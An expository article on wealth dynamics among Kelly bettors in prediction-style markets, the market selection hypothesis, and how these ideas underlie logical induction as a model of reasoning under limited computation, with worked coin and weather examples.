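# Wealth dynamics among traders as a model of bounded reasoning

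## Markets as a picture of a reasoner with limited computation

Wealth dynamics is the study of how money moves among traders who bet against one another repeatedly. Economists have used it for decades to ask which traders keep their money, and whether those traders have accurate beliefs. Some theorists of reasoning use the same idea to model a single mind. In their models, every statement the mind might believe has a price, simple programs buy and sell at those prices, and the prices serve as the mind's probabilities.

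The most fully developed model of this kind is logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. It addresses the old problem of how to form sensible beliefs about a question when the answer follows from what one already knows but there is no time to work it out.

### Why a bounded reasoner cannot be fully coherent

Probabilities are coherent when they obey the laws of probability theory. Under those laws, a logical truth has probability 1, and no statement has a higher probability than anything it implies. These requirements cause trouble for mathematical statements, though not for coin tosses.

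*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. Alternatively, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer may be unsure of the output because they haven't done the calculation. They can remove this second kind, called logical uncertainty, by thinking alone.

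If the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the sentence must have probability 0. Most people would give it a probability of one in ten, which is incoherent in either case.

A whole theorem raises the same difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no proof until Levent Alpöge announced one on 20 November 2026, the date given in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). A perfectly coherent reasoner who accepted the usual axioms in 1859 would have been certain of the hypothesis at once. Mathematicians instead weighed evidence for it, as they do for other conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues recall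 that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were inclined to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not use probability theory to work out how much more.

The statistician Leonard Savage put the complaint in terms of money in a 1967 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to account for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. The statistician I. J. Good later replaced the question about the digit with one about an imagined accomplice who knows it and reveals only part of the information. A reasoner can be coherently unsure of what the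 accomplice knows, but that is a different question from the one about π. Other writers keep full coherence as the ideal and measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. Still others apply the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this last approach doesn't settle which probability to assign in the meantime.

A bounded reasoner is one that cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. The term resembles Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", a broader idea that also covers limited access to information.

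### Probabilities as prices and ways of thinking as traders

The classical defence of coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats a person's probability for a statement as the price at which that person will buy or sell a bet on it. If the person's probabilities break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of bets, each acceptable at those prices, that loses the person money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book.

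This standard is far too strict for a bounded reasoner, because only a reasoner who knew every logical fact could meet it. The bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, a point that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Suppose the reasoner prices "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and the bookmaker has computed the digit and found a 7. The bookmaker then pays 10 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar.

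"Logical Induction" still tests a reasoner by betting against it, but considers only traders with limited computation. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and traders may buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly releases proved sentences as trading continues. Only traders whose strategies a computer can generate in polynomial time count, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit, and the paper gives an algorithm, built from traders on budgets, that produces one.

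A trader here is a way of thinking turned into a betting rule. For example, a trader who has observed that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s might buy "the next digit is a 7" below 10 cents and sell it above. Another trader might use logic. Suppose a certain program returns a single number, and the market prices "it returns 0" at 60 cents and "it returns 1" at 70 cents. At most one of these can be true, so a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and owes at most $1, gaining at least 30 cents without running the program. If such mispricings kept appearing, the trader's winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor rules this out, so the mispricings must disappear, often long before the theorem prover settles the individual cases.

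Garrabrant and colleagues compare their reading of prices to the one in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012), which studies markets where people trade contracts on events such as elections. In a prediction market, as in the economists' models, the traders' own bets determine the price, but in the definition of a logical inductor, the reasoner posts the prices and the traders bet against it, so results about the first kind of market do not automatically hold for the second.

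### The terms, in one small market

Ann and Ben bet every day on whether it will rain the next day. Ann has $60 and Ben has $40. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 30%.

A state security is a contract that pays $1 if a named outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call it an Arrow security, after Kenneth Arrow. A price of 60 cents for the rain security means a market probability of 60%. A trader's wealth share is their fraction of all the money in the market; Ann's is 0.6.

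A complete market is one in which traders can buy a bet on every distinguishable outcome. With two outcomes, a rain security and a dry security are enough. If the weather could be sun, rain or snow, cash and a sun security would not be enough, because nobody could bet on rain against snow. In general, a complete market needs at least as many independent assets as outcomes (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*). Traders in such a market can combine ordinary assets to reproduce any state security, so the theory can work with state securities alone.

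Kelly betting means dividing one's wealth among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities one assigns them. Suppose Ann has $60 and puts 80% of it on rain and the rest on dry weather, while Ben has $40 and puts 30% on rain and the rest on dry weather. Together they spend $60 on rain and $40 on dry weather. Each security pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Since only one kind will pay, their $100 can back 100 securities of each kind, so the prices are 60 cents for rain and 40 cents for dry weather.

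| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Money before the bet | $60 | $40 |
| Probability of rain | 80% | 30% |
| Spent on rain / on dry | $48 / $12 | $12 / $28 |
| Securities held, rain / dry | 80 / 30 | 20 / 70 |
| Money after a rainy day | $80 | $20 |
| Money after a dry day | $30 | $70 |

The price of 60 cents is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of Kelly bettors, and that each bettor's share of the wealth then changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability of a hypothesis. The proof assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price.

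Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. To see why a trader would want that, suppose Ann is right about the 80% and the price stays at 60 cents. If she staked everything on rain every day, her expected wealth would grow by a third each day, but she would have only about an 11% chance of having any money left after ten days. Staking a small fixed sum would keep her safe from ruin, but her gains wouldn't compound. With Kelly betting, her wealth grows at a long-run rate of about 9.6% a day.

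The remaining terms describe the long run. A trader survives if their wealth share does not tend to zero, for example if it never drops below 5%. A trader vanishes if their share tends to zero, even if it never reaches zero, as with a share of 1/n on day n. A trader dominates if their share tends to one. If the true chance of rain is 80%, Ben vanishes and Ann dominates. After ten days, eight of them rainy, Ben's $40 has shrunk to about 32 cents.

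Authors define survival slightly differently. Easley and colleagues require the share to stay above some fixed level in the long run. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, looks at the consumption of groups of traders and requires only that a group's consumption keep returning to such a level, even if it falls towards zero in between.

### The market selection hypothesis

The idea that competition sorts good decision-makers from bad ones entered modern economics as an argument about firms. Critics had complained that no manager has the information to maximize profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that economists don't need such managers, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear however they made their decisions. In one of his illustrations, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random,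 and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist can still predict where people will continue to drive.

Alchian made weaker claims for this process than later writers did. A firm survives by being better than its actual rivals: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." He also gave luck a large role. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians match coins in pairs, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started.

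Milton Friedman's 1953 version is bolder. He argued that a business prospers and gains the means to expand if, for whatever reason, it acts as a rational and informed maximizer would. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive only with outside money. Natural selection, he concluded, "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximize profits (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008). He argued similarly that speculators can make prices less stable in general only if on average they sell low and buy high, which loses money (as worded in *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets*, Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2010). Stein's *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation* (1987) reports that a series of counterexamples followed, and adds one in which new speculators, all of them rational, make prices less informative for existing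 traders.

In 1964, Paul Cootner extended the argument to forecasters and the accuracy of their beliefs. He argued that a group that predicts stock prices better than average will accumulate wealth, so its forecasts will have more influence on the price, which will move closer to the true value. The name "market selection hypothesis" came later, from Blume and Easley, who began working on the question in 1981.

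Cootner's sentence combines the claim that accurate traders end up with the wealth and the claim that prices end up accurate. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) similarly distinguish whether profit-maximizing firms are the ones that survive from whether the economy in the long run behaves as if only profit maximizers existed. Their earlier model shows why this distinction is needed. Only profit maximizers persist in any steady state of the model, but the economy may never settle into a steady state, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

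With Ann and Ben, the second claim follows from the first because the price is a wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, so it can differ from Ann's belief by at most Ben's wealth share. After the ten days above, the price is about 79.8 cents. Massari credits Alvaro Sandroni, and Blume and Easley, with proving both claims more generally, for complete markets with finitely many traders and bounded total resources, under standard assumptions about preferences.

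Outside those conditions, either claim can hold without the other. Massari cites models in which inaccurate traders lose all their wealth but still distort prices forever. This can happen when those traders are overconfident about assets that pay only in extremely unlikely events. In his own model, the accurate traders lose all their wealth, yet the prices of short-lived assets still become accurate. Even in a single day's trading, the price can be correct when every trader is wrong. For example, if the true chance of rain is 80%, and half the money belongs to a Kelly bettor who puts it at 90% and half to one who puts it at 70%, the price is 80 cents.

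Economists' theorems establish which traders get rich. Anyone using a market as a model of reasoning also needs to know whether the resulting beliefs are good, a question that matters more for this purpose and is harder to state. Rain has a frequency, so an economist can say what an accurate belief about rain would be. The 87,653rd digit of π either is a 7 or is not, and believing to degree 10% that it is a 7 is reasonable only for someone who has not had time to compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use other standards. For example, about 30% of the sentences a good reasoner believes to degree 30% should turn out true, and the reasoner should not be nearly certain of anything without a proof. Wealth does not directly measure whether a trader meets these standards, since a trader can get rich merely by being less foolish than the others.

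## How betting moves wealth and reproduces Bayes' rule

In a market of Kelly bettors, an exact formula gives the wealth a trader gains by forecasting more accurately than the others. Bayes' rule uses the same formula to update the probability of a hypothesis. From this formula, we can derive how fast accurate traders grow richer relative to the others, and a limit on how much worse the market's prices can be than the best trader's forecasts.

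### Why a Kelly bettor can ignore the price

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) introduced the betting rule with a story about a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire before anyone else. The teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and will double their money with each game. If the wire sometimes garbles a result, staking everything would eventually ruin the gambler, and a smaller stake makes their money grow fastest. When the wire is right 80% of the time, the best stake is 60% of the gambler's money on every game, and the money then grows by about 21% a game.

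The rule uses a logarithm because wealth multiplies from bet to bet. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and over many bets the average term in that sum approaches its expected value. The rule doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money.

Now let a trader divide all their money between heads contracts and tails contracts on the toss of a coin. Call the price of a heads contract m, so that a tails contract costs 1 − m. Call the trader's probability of heads p, and the fraction of their wealth they put on heads a. Each dollar put on heads buys 1/m contracts, so heads multiplies the trader's wealth by a/m, and tails multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − m). The expected logarithm of that factor is

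p log(a/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − a)/(1 − m)).

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so m appears only in terms that don't depend on a. The trader therefore needs to maximize p log a + (1 − p) log(1 − a). Its slope is p/a − (1 − p)/(1 − a), which is zero when a = p.

The best split of the money is thus the same at every price. A trader still makes a larger net bet on heads when heads contracts are cheaper, because the two kinds of contract partly cancel. A trader with $100 who puts the chance of heads at 70% spends $70 on heads and $30 on tails. At a price of 60 cents for heads, this buys about 117 heads contracts and 75 tails contracts. Seventy-five pairs of opposite contracts pay $75 whatever happens, so the trader has in effect kept $75 in cash and bet $25 on heads. At a price of 50 cents, the same split is equivalent to keeping $60 and betting $40.

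### From stakes to prices, and from prices to wealth

Suppose that all the money in the market comes to $1, and that trader i has the share wᵢ of it and gives heads the probability pᵢ. Trader i then puts wᵢpᵢ on heads. As in Ann and Ben's market, the price of heads follows from the total that the traders spend on it. Here $1 backs exactly one heads contract, so the price is that total:

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

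This price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. *Condorcet Markets* (2023), which treats the case of equal wealth, notes that no other price clears the market.

Trader i spends wᵢpᵢ on heads at price m, and so holds wᵢpᵢ/m heads contracts. If the coin lands heads, these pay $1 each and the tails contracts pay nothing. The same reasoning applies to tails:

- new share after heads = wᵢ × pᵢ / m
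- new share after tails = wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − m)

A trader's share grows whenever the trader's probability for the actual outcome was higher than the market's.

Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then divides by the overall probability of what happened, which is the average of the probabilities all the hypotheses assigned to it, weighted by their priors. If each trader stands for a hypothesis and the trader's wealth share for its prior, then the overall probability is the price, and the new wealth share is the posterior probability.

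### One toss, and many

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Trader A puts the chance of heads at 0.7, trader B puts it at 0.5, and each starts with half the money. The price of heads is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the coin lands heads, A's share of the money becomes 0.5 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.583, and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.417. The price for the next toss is then 0.583 × 0.7 + 0.417 × 0.5 = 0.617. If the coin lands tails, A's share falls to 0.375, B's rises to 0.625, and the next price is 0.575.

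A Bayesian who initially thought the coin's chance of heads was equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5 would get the same numbers. They would give the first toss a 60% chance of heads. After seeing heads, they would give the 0.7 hypothesis a probability of 58.3% and the next toss a 61.7% chance of heads. The order of the tosses doesn't affect the Bayesian's final beliefs or the final wealth shares. One head and one tail, in either order, leave A with 45.7% of the money.

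The price moved only because money passed between A and B, whose beliefs stayed the same. If a trader revised their beliefs between tosses, they would use the new probability for the next toss, and the formulas would still apply.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) distinguish several ways a market can predict well. It can balance its traders' beliefs, as it does here when the errors of A and B cancel in the opening price. It can select beliefs by moving money to better forecasters. Traders can also learn from prices what other people know, which these Kelly bettors don't try to do.

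With more traders, the market can represent a wider range of hypotheses. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had occurred so far. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders at that point had beliefs near two thirds. Wealth across all 100 traders followed almost exactly the curve that Bayes' rule gives for someone who began by thinking every frequency equally likely and then saw 10 successes in 15 trials. That person would put the chance of another success at 11/17, or about 65%.

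The simulations also showed that when only some traders are Kelly bettors, wealth still moves among those traders as Bayes' rule requires. This follows from the update formula. Heads multiplies A's wealth by 0.7/m and B's by 0.5/m, so it multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.7/0.5. The price m cancels, so other traders can move it without affecting how A does relative to B.

The correspondence also holds when a probability is zero. If a hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens, its posterior probability is zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Likewise, a Kelly bettor who is certain of tails puts nothing on heads and loses everything on the first head.

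### How fast the more accurate trader pulls ahead

Because the price drops out of the comparison between two traders, it is easy to follow the ratio of their wealth over many tosses. Each head adds log(pᵢ/pⱼ) to the logarithm of the ratio of trader i's wealth to trader j's, and each tail adds log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pⱼ)). Suppose the tosses are independent and the true chance of heads is q. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of heads settles at q, so the logarithm of the ratio grows at an average rate per toss of

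q log(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1 − q) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pⱼ)).

This expression has a simpler reading in terms of relative entropy, the average penalty for using the probability p when the true probability is q:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The penalty is zero if p equals q, and positive otherwise. The growth rate above is trader j's relative entropy minus trader i's, D(q, pⱼ) − D(q, pᵢ). Easley and colleagues give the same law for any finite number of outcomes. A trader therefore vanishes if anyone else in the market has a lower relative entropy.

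For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the relative entropy in natural logarithms is 0.0226 for A's belief of 0.7 and 0.0201 for B's belief of 0.5. A third trader, C, puts the chance of heads at 0.6 and so has a relative entropy of zero. On average, C's wealth grows by about 2.3% a toss relative to A's and about 2.0% relative to B's. If the three start with equal wealth and exactly 60% of the tosses land heads, their shares change as follows.

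| Tosses | A (believes 0.7) | B (believes 0.5) | C (believes 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 30.5% | 31.3% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

C ends up with almost all the money, even though the opening price is already correct and gives C no reason to bet. On the first toss, C holds equal numbers of heads and tails contracts, so its wealth doesn't change, while A and B bet against each other. If the coin lands heads, A gains at B's expense and the price rises to 0.611. C now considers heads slightly overpriced and bets on tails. On average, C profits whenever gains and losses between A and B move the price away from 0.6, and this continues until A and B have almost nothing left.

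The law describes the long run, and small differences in accuracy can take many tosses to show. After 100 tosses, A has about a 13% chance of being richer than C, which happens if 66 or more land heads. After 1,000 tosses, that chance falls to roughly one in 2,000.

A could not outgrow C in the long run by using a cleverer betting rule. Kelly proved only that his gambler eventually overtakes anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and left open whether someone could do better by varying their stakes. *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) gives a later theorem that covers any rule. For the coin, the proof begins with a rival who bets a fraction a of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails. Heads multiplies the ratio of the rival's wealth to C's by a/0.6, and tails multiplies it by (1 − a)/0.4. The expected multiplier is 0.6 × a/0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − a)/0.4, which equals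 1 for any a. So if the rival and C start with equal wealth, the expected ratio stays at 1, and at any given time the chance that the rival is at least 20 times as rich as C is at most one in 20. Therefore no rival can keep up a higher growth rate than C's.

Blume also shows that part of the law holds for assets other than state securities, such as shares that pay something in every outcome. A trader who believes the probabilities are p when they are really q, and who invests to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, loses at most D(q, p) of growth per round compared with a trader who knows q. With state securities, the loss is exactly D(q, p).

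*Evolution and market behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) generalized C's victory by examining which rules for saving and investing win when prices depend on the traders' own choices. Blume and Easley later summarized the result by saying that selection depends on the expected growth rate of a trader's wealth share. If one trader's rule has the highest growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices end up as they would be if nobody else were trading. A trader has the highest growth rate if they save at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and divide those savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the outcomes, given everything that has happened so far.

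This supports Cootner's claim about accurate forecasters, but it gives only limited support to Friedman's claim about rational behaviour. A trader may know the true probabilities, pursue a consistent goal and still choose a portfolio with a lower growth rate, for example because they dislike risk more than a Kelly bettor does. In this model, that trader can lose all their money to someone whose behaviour no consistent goal could explain.

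### A guarantee for any sequence of outcomes

Beygelzimer and colleagues give a second guarantee that, unlike the relative entropy law, doesn't need a true probability that stays the same from toss to toss, or any true probability. It concerns log loss, a standard way of scoring forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses log(1/p) points, which is 0.01 for a forecast of 99%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. One can score the market the same way, using its prices as forecasts.

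The theorem is that, for every trader and every number of rounds, the market's total log loss is at most the trader's total log loss plus log(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1% of the wealth, log(1/w) is 4.6, the same as the log loss from giving a 1% chance to one event that then happens. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so over 1,000 rounds the market's excess loss averages less than 0.005 per round.

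The proof uses the wealth update and one fact about money. In each round, the trader's share changes by the factor pᵢ/m, where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Multiplying these factors over all rounds gives

final share = w × e^(market's total loss − trader's total loss).

No trader can own more than all the money, so the final share is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

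The same equation gives the exact size of the gap. In the market with A, B and C, C's share rose from 33.3% to 80.8% over 100 tosses, a factor of about 2.42. C's total loss was 67.3 points, and the market's was greater by log 2.42, or 0.89 points. The theorem's upper limit on the gap is log 3, or 1.10 points, which the gap approaches only as C's share approaches 100%.

The theorem holds however the outcomes are chosen. An adversary could look at each price and then pick the outcome that the price implies is less likely. The market would lose at least 0.69 points a round, or 69 points over 100 rounds. But by the theorem, any trader who started with 1% of the money must have lost at least 64.7 points over the same rounds. The prices are poor predictions of a sequence only if no trader with a reasonable starting share predicted it well.

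The theorem can also be derived from the probability of the whole sequence. The product of the prices of the outcomes that occurred equals the average of the probabilities that the traders gave to the entire sequence, weighted by their starting wealth. An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the market's total loss is never lower than the best trader's. The average also can't be lower than any one trader's probability multiplied by that trader's share of the starting wealth, which is equivalent to the theorem.

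If a thousand traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss is at most 6.9 points above that of the best trader. With a million traders, the figure is 13.8. A market can therefore include a very large number of forecasting methods, most of them useless, without making its prices much less accurate. But the traders' forecasts limit how good the prices can be. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss. But if the traders never change the probability they each give to heads, as A, B and C don't, every trader loses an average of at least 0.69 points a toss over any even number of tosses, and so does the market.

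### What the derivation assumes

These results require traders to reinvest their wealth. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. His money then adds up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return. Traders can still spend some of their wealth without changing the results, as long as they all spend the same fraction. In Blume and Easley's version, each trader consumes the same fixed fraction of their wealth every period and invests the rest, so the fraction cancels out of any comparison between two traders.

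Wealth follows Bayes' rule only if traders also stake the full Kelly amount. Many real gamblers bet only a fraction of it, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting on a belief between the trader's own and the price. For example, a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 and bets half the Kelly amount at a price of 0.6 bets like a full Kelly bettor who believes it is 0.65. The price is still an average of beliefs, but cautious traders have less weight in it. When the researchers simulated 100 traders who each bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price didn't settle down even though the frequency of the event did. The price followed recent outcomes more closely than older ones, and wealth remained more evenly spread than Bayes' rule would have made it.

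The traders also take the price as given, meaning that they ignore their own effect on it and don't treat it as evidence of what others know. Ignoring their own effect is unrealistic in the market with only A and B, where A owns half the money and moves the price considerably. If A took this into account while B kept to an even split, A would put about 64% on heads instead of 70%, and the price would be about 57 cents instead of 60. The wealth update would still be correct with 64% in place of 70%, since it depends only on what traders stake. But the price would be an average of the traders' stakes rather than their beliefs, and A's wealth share would be the posterior probability of a hypothesis that A doesn't hold. For a trader with a very small share of the money, accounting for their own effect on the price makes a negligible difference.

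The market must be complete, so that B can bet on tails as easily as A bets on heads. Trading must also be without fees. When a racetrack takes a cut of the stakes, bets that cancel return less than they cost, so a gambler can't use them to hold money back. Kelly shows that the best stakes then depend on the odds.

Finally, every bet must settle. In the coin market, the winners collect after each toss, and the next toss begins with the new wealth shares. If traders bet on a mathematical conjecture that nobody ever proves or refutes, the money they staked never reaches the better forecaster.

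## How fast a trader must learn to survive

A, B and C never changed their beliefs about the coin. Most forecasters learn as they go, and one who starts out ignorant may eventually forecast as well as anyone. Whether they still have any money by then depends on how quickly they learned. Easley and colleagues calculate how quickly a trader must learn to survive by connecting economists' work on Bayesian traders with computer scientists' work on betting algorithms. The two fields had studied similar problems but rarely cited each other.

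### Regret and relative wealth

A trader's regret is the gap between the log growth of their wealth and what it would have been under the best fixed betting rule, chosen after seeing all the outcomes. For a coin, that rule bets a share of wealth on heads equal to the share of tosses that landed heads, so if 64 of 100 tosses land heads, it bets 64%. C, who bets 60% on heads, has a regret of 0.34 points, and A, who bets 70%, has a regret of 0.83.

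Write aₜ for the fraction of their wealth that a trader staked on the outcome that occurred in round t. Prices cancel here too, so the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = (the largest Σ log aₜ that any fixed rule achieves) − Σ log aₜ.

For two traders, n and m, the best fixed rule is the same, so it cancels as well when we subtract one regret from the other:

log(n's wealth / m's wealth) = m's regret − n's regret + log(n's starting wealth / m's starting wealth).

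If A and C start with equal wealth, C is therefore e^0.49 ≈ 1.63 times as rich as A after those 100 tosses. The equation is exact after any number of rounds, however the traders choose their bets.

Easley and colleagues derive their survival theorem from it. A trader survives if and only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. If the gap between their regret and a rival's grows without limit, however slowly, the trader vanishes.

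This is a much stricter standard than the one in online learning, the branch of computer science that studies decisions made round by round. Researchers there count an algorithm as successful, and call it a no-regret learner, if its regret per round tends to zero. A simple method that adjusts the stakes a little after each outcome keeps regret to about √T after T rounds. More refined methods keep it to a multiple of log T, whatever the outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, log T is only 9.2, or less than a thousandth of a point per round, but a rival whose regret had stayed near zero would be about 10,000 times as rich as a trader with that regret. A trader with a regret of 2 log T would also see its share of the wealth shrink toward zero against a rival with a regret of log T.

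Even a trader who knows the true odds of a coin should expect some regret, because the tosses rarely match those odds exactly. Easley and colleagues calculate that, with S possible outcomes, this informed trader's expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2, which is 1/2 for a coin. Since it stays near that limit however many rounds are played, a trader who wants to survive against an informed rival must also keep their regret from growing indefinitely.

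### The price of having more to learn

A Bayesian with a short list of models can learn fast enough to survive if the true model is on the list. The Bayesian ends up with exactly as much money as if they had split their starting wealth among Kelly bettors, one for each model, in proportion to the prior probabilities. One of those bettors uses the true model, so if the list has three equally likely models, the Bayesian always has at least a third of the wealth of an informed trader who started with the same amount. Their regret is at most log 3, or 1.10 points, above the informed trader's.

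Easley and colleagues simulated two such Bayesians in a market with two outcomes, where the true chance of the first was 70%. One trader considered chances of 80%, 70% and 60%, and the other also considered 50%. They started with equal wealth, and each gave equal weight to every model on their list. Both survived, and the trader with the shorter list kept the larger share. The formula gives the first trader a third of an informed trader's wealth in the long run and the second a quarter, so they split the market about 57% to 43%.

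A trader who knows nothing about the coin might begin by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k heads in t tosses, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(t + 2). These forecasts converge to the true odds, but after t tosses they are typically still off by an amount proportional to 1/√t. For small errors, relative entropy is proportional to the square of the error, and here it is about 1/(2t) for the next toss. Over T tosses, these losses add up to about ½ log T, which has no upper limit. A Bayesian with a finite list of models avoids this because the weight on the wrong models shrinks exponentially, which keeps the total loss finite.

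More generally, a Bayesian learning d unknown parameters loses about (d/2) log T, according to a formula that the statisticians Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron published in 1990. Easley and colleagues conclude that such a trader cannot survive against an informed trader or against a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth.

For the coin, we can calculate the loss exactly. The learner who starts with every chance equally likely is richer or poorer than an informed trader in proportion to the probability each gave to the whole sequence. The informed trader's probability for a sequence with k heads is larger than the learner's by the factor

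(T + 1) × (the true probability of getting exactly k heads in T tosses).

For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the probability of exactly 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses is about 0.0081, so the factor is about 81 and the learner has about 1/81 of the informed trader's wealth. Up to a constant factor, this agrees with the rule of thumb that ½ log T of extra regret leaves a learner with 1/√T of the wealth, which is 1/100 here. The constant depends on the coin's true odds and on how closely the tosses match them.

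The table compares this learner with two Bayesians who each consider three models. It gives each trader's wealth as a percentage of an informed trader's, assuming that they all started with equal wealth and that exactly 60% of the tosses landed heads.

| Tosses | Considers 50%, 60%, 70% | Considers every chance | Considers 50%, 61%, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 12% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
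| 100,000 | 33% | 0.4% | less than a billionth |

The loss is far greater with more parameters. A six-sided die has five, because its six probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that every possible set of probabilities is equally likely and bets on 10,000 rolls of a fair die, in which the faces come up about equally often. An informed trader would end up about 180 million times as rich as the learner.

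In return, the open-minded learner gets a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. Easley and colleagues point out that the learner bets exactly as a standard no-regret algorithm, exponential weights, does at a particular setting. In the worst case, that algorithm guarantees a regret of at most about d log T, twice the learner's regret when the odds are steady. For the coin, the learner always has at least 1/(T + 1) of the wealth of the best fixed rule, even if an adversary picks every outcome.

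### Selection by the size of the parameter space

Economists had reached a related conclusion without using regret. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that, all else equal (including how much traders save), complete markets favour Bayesians who don't rule out the truth. Among those Bayesians, markets select by the size of the parameter space, the set of possibilities each trader considers.

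Suppose one Bayesian trader has more parameters to learn than another. Blume and Easley find that if the truth lies in the smaller parameter space, the trader with the larger space vanishes "in probability", meaning that the chance of their holding more than any given share of wealth tends to zero. If the truth lies only in the larger space, the trader with the smaller space vanishes, except for a set of truths to which the other trader's prior gives probability zero. For example, a trader who assumes that a coin is fair will drive out one who tries to learn its odds if the coin is fair, but will lose to that rival if it is biased.

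Differences of a few multiples of log T are easy to get wrong. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gives a counterexample to a theorem in Blume and Easley's paper that states a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish. Massari later explained that Blume and Easley's measure of accuracy can give wrong results when differences are this small. The coin calculation doesn't depend on that measure, because it compares the traders' wealth directly.

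### Wrong models and careless updating

The last column of the table shows a Bayesian whose models all miss the truth. Their weight settles on the closest model, here 61%, and from then on they lose only about 0.0002 points a toss, but the loss never shrinks. For about 17,000 tosses, the Bayesian who considers 50%, 61% and 70% stays ahead of the learner who considers every probability. After 100,000 tosses, the learner is more than ten million times as rich as the Bayesian. Easley and colleagues prove that any no-regret learner eventually ruins a Bayesian whose models omit the truth.

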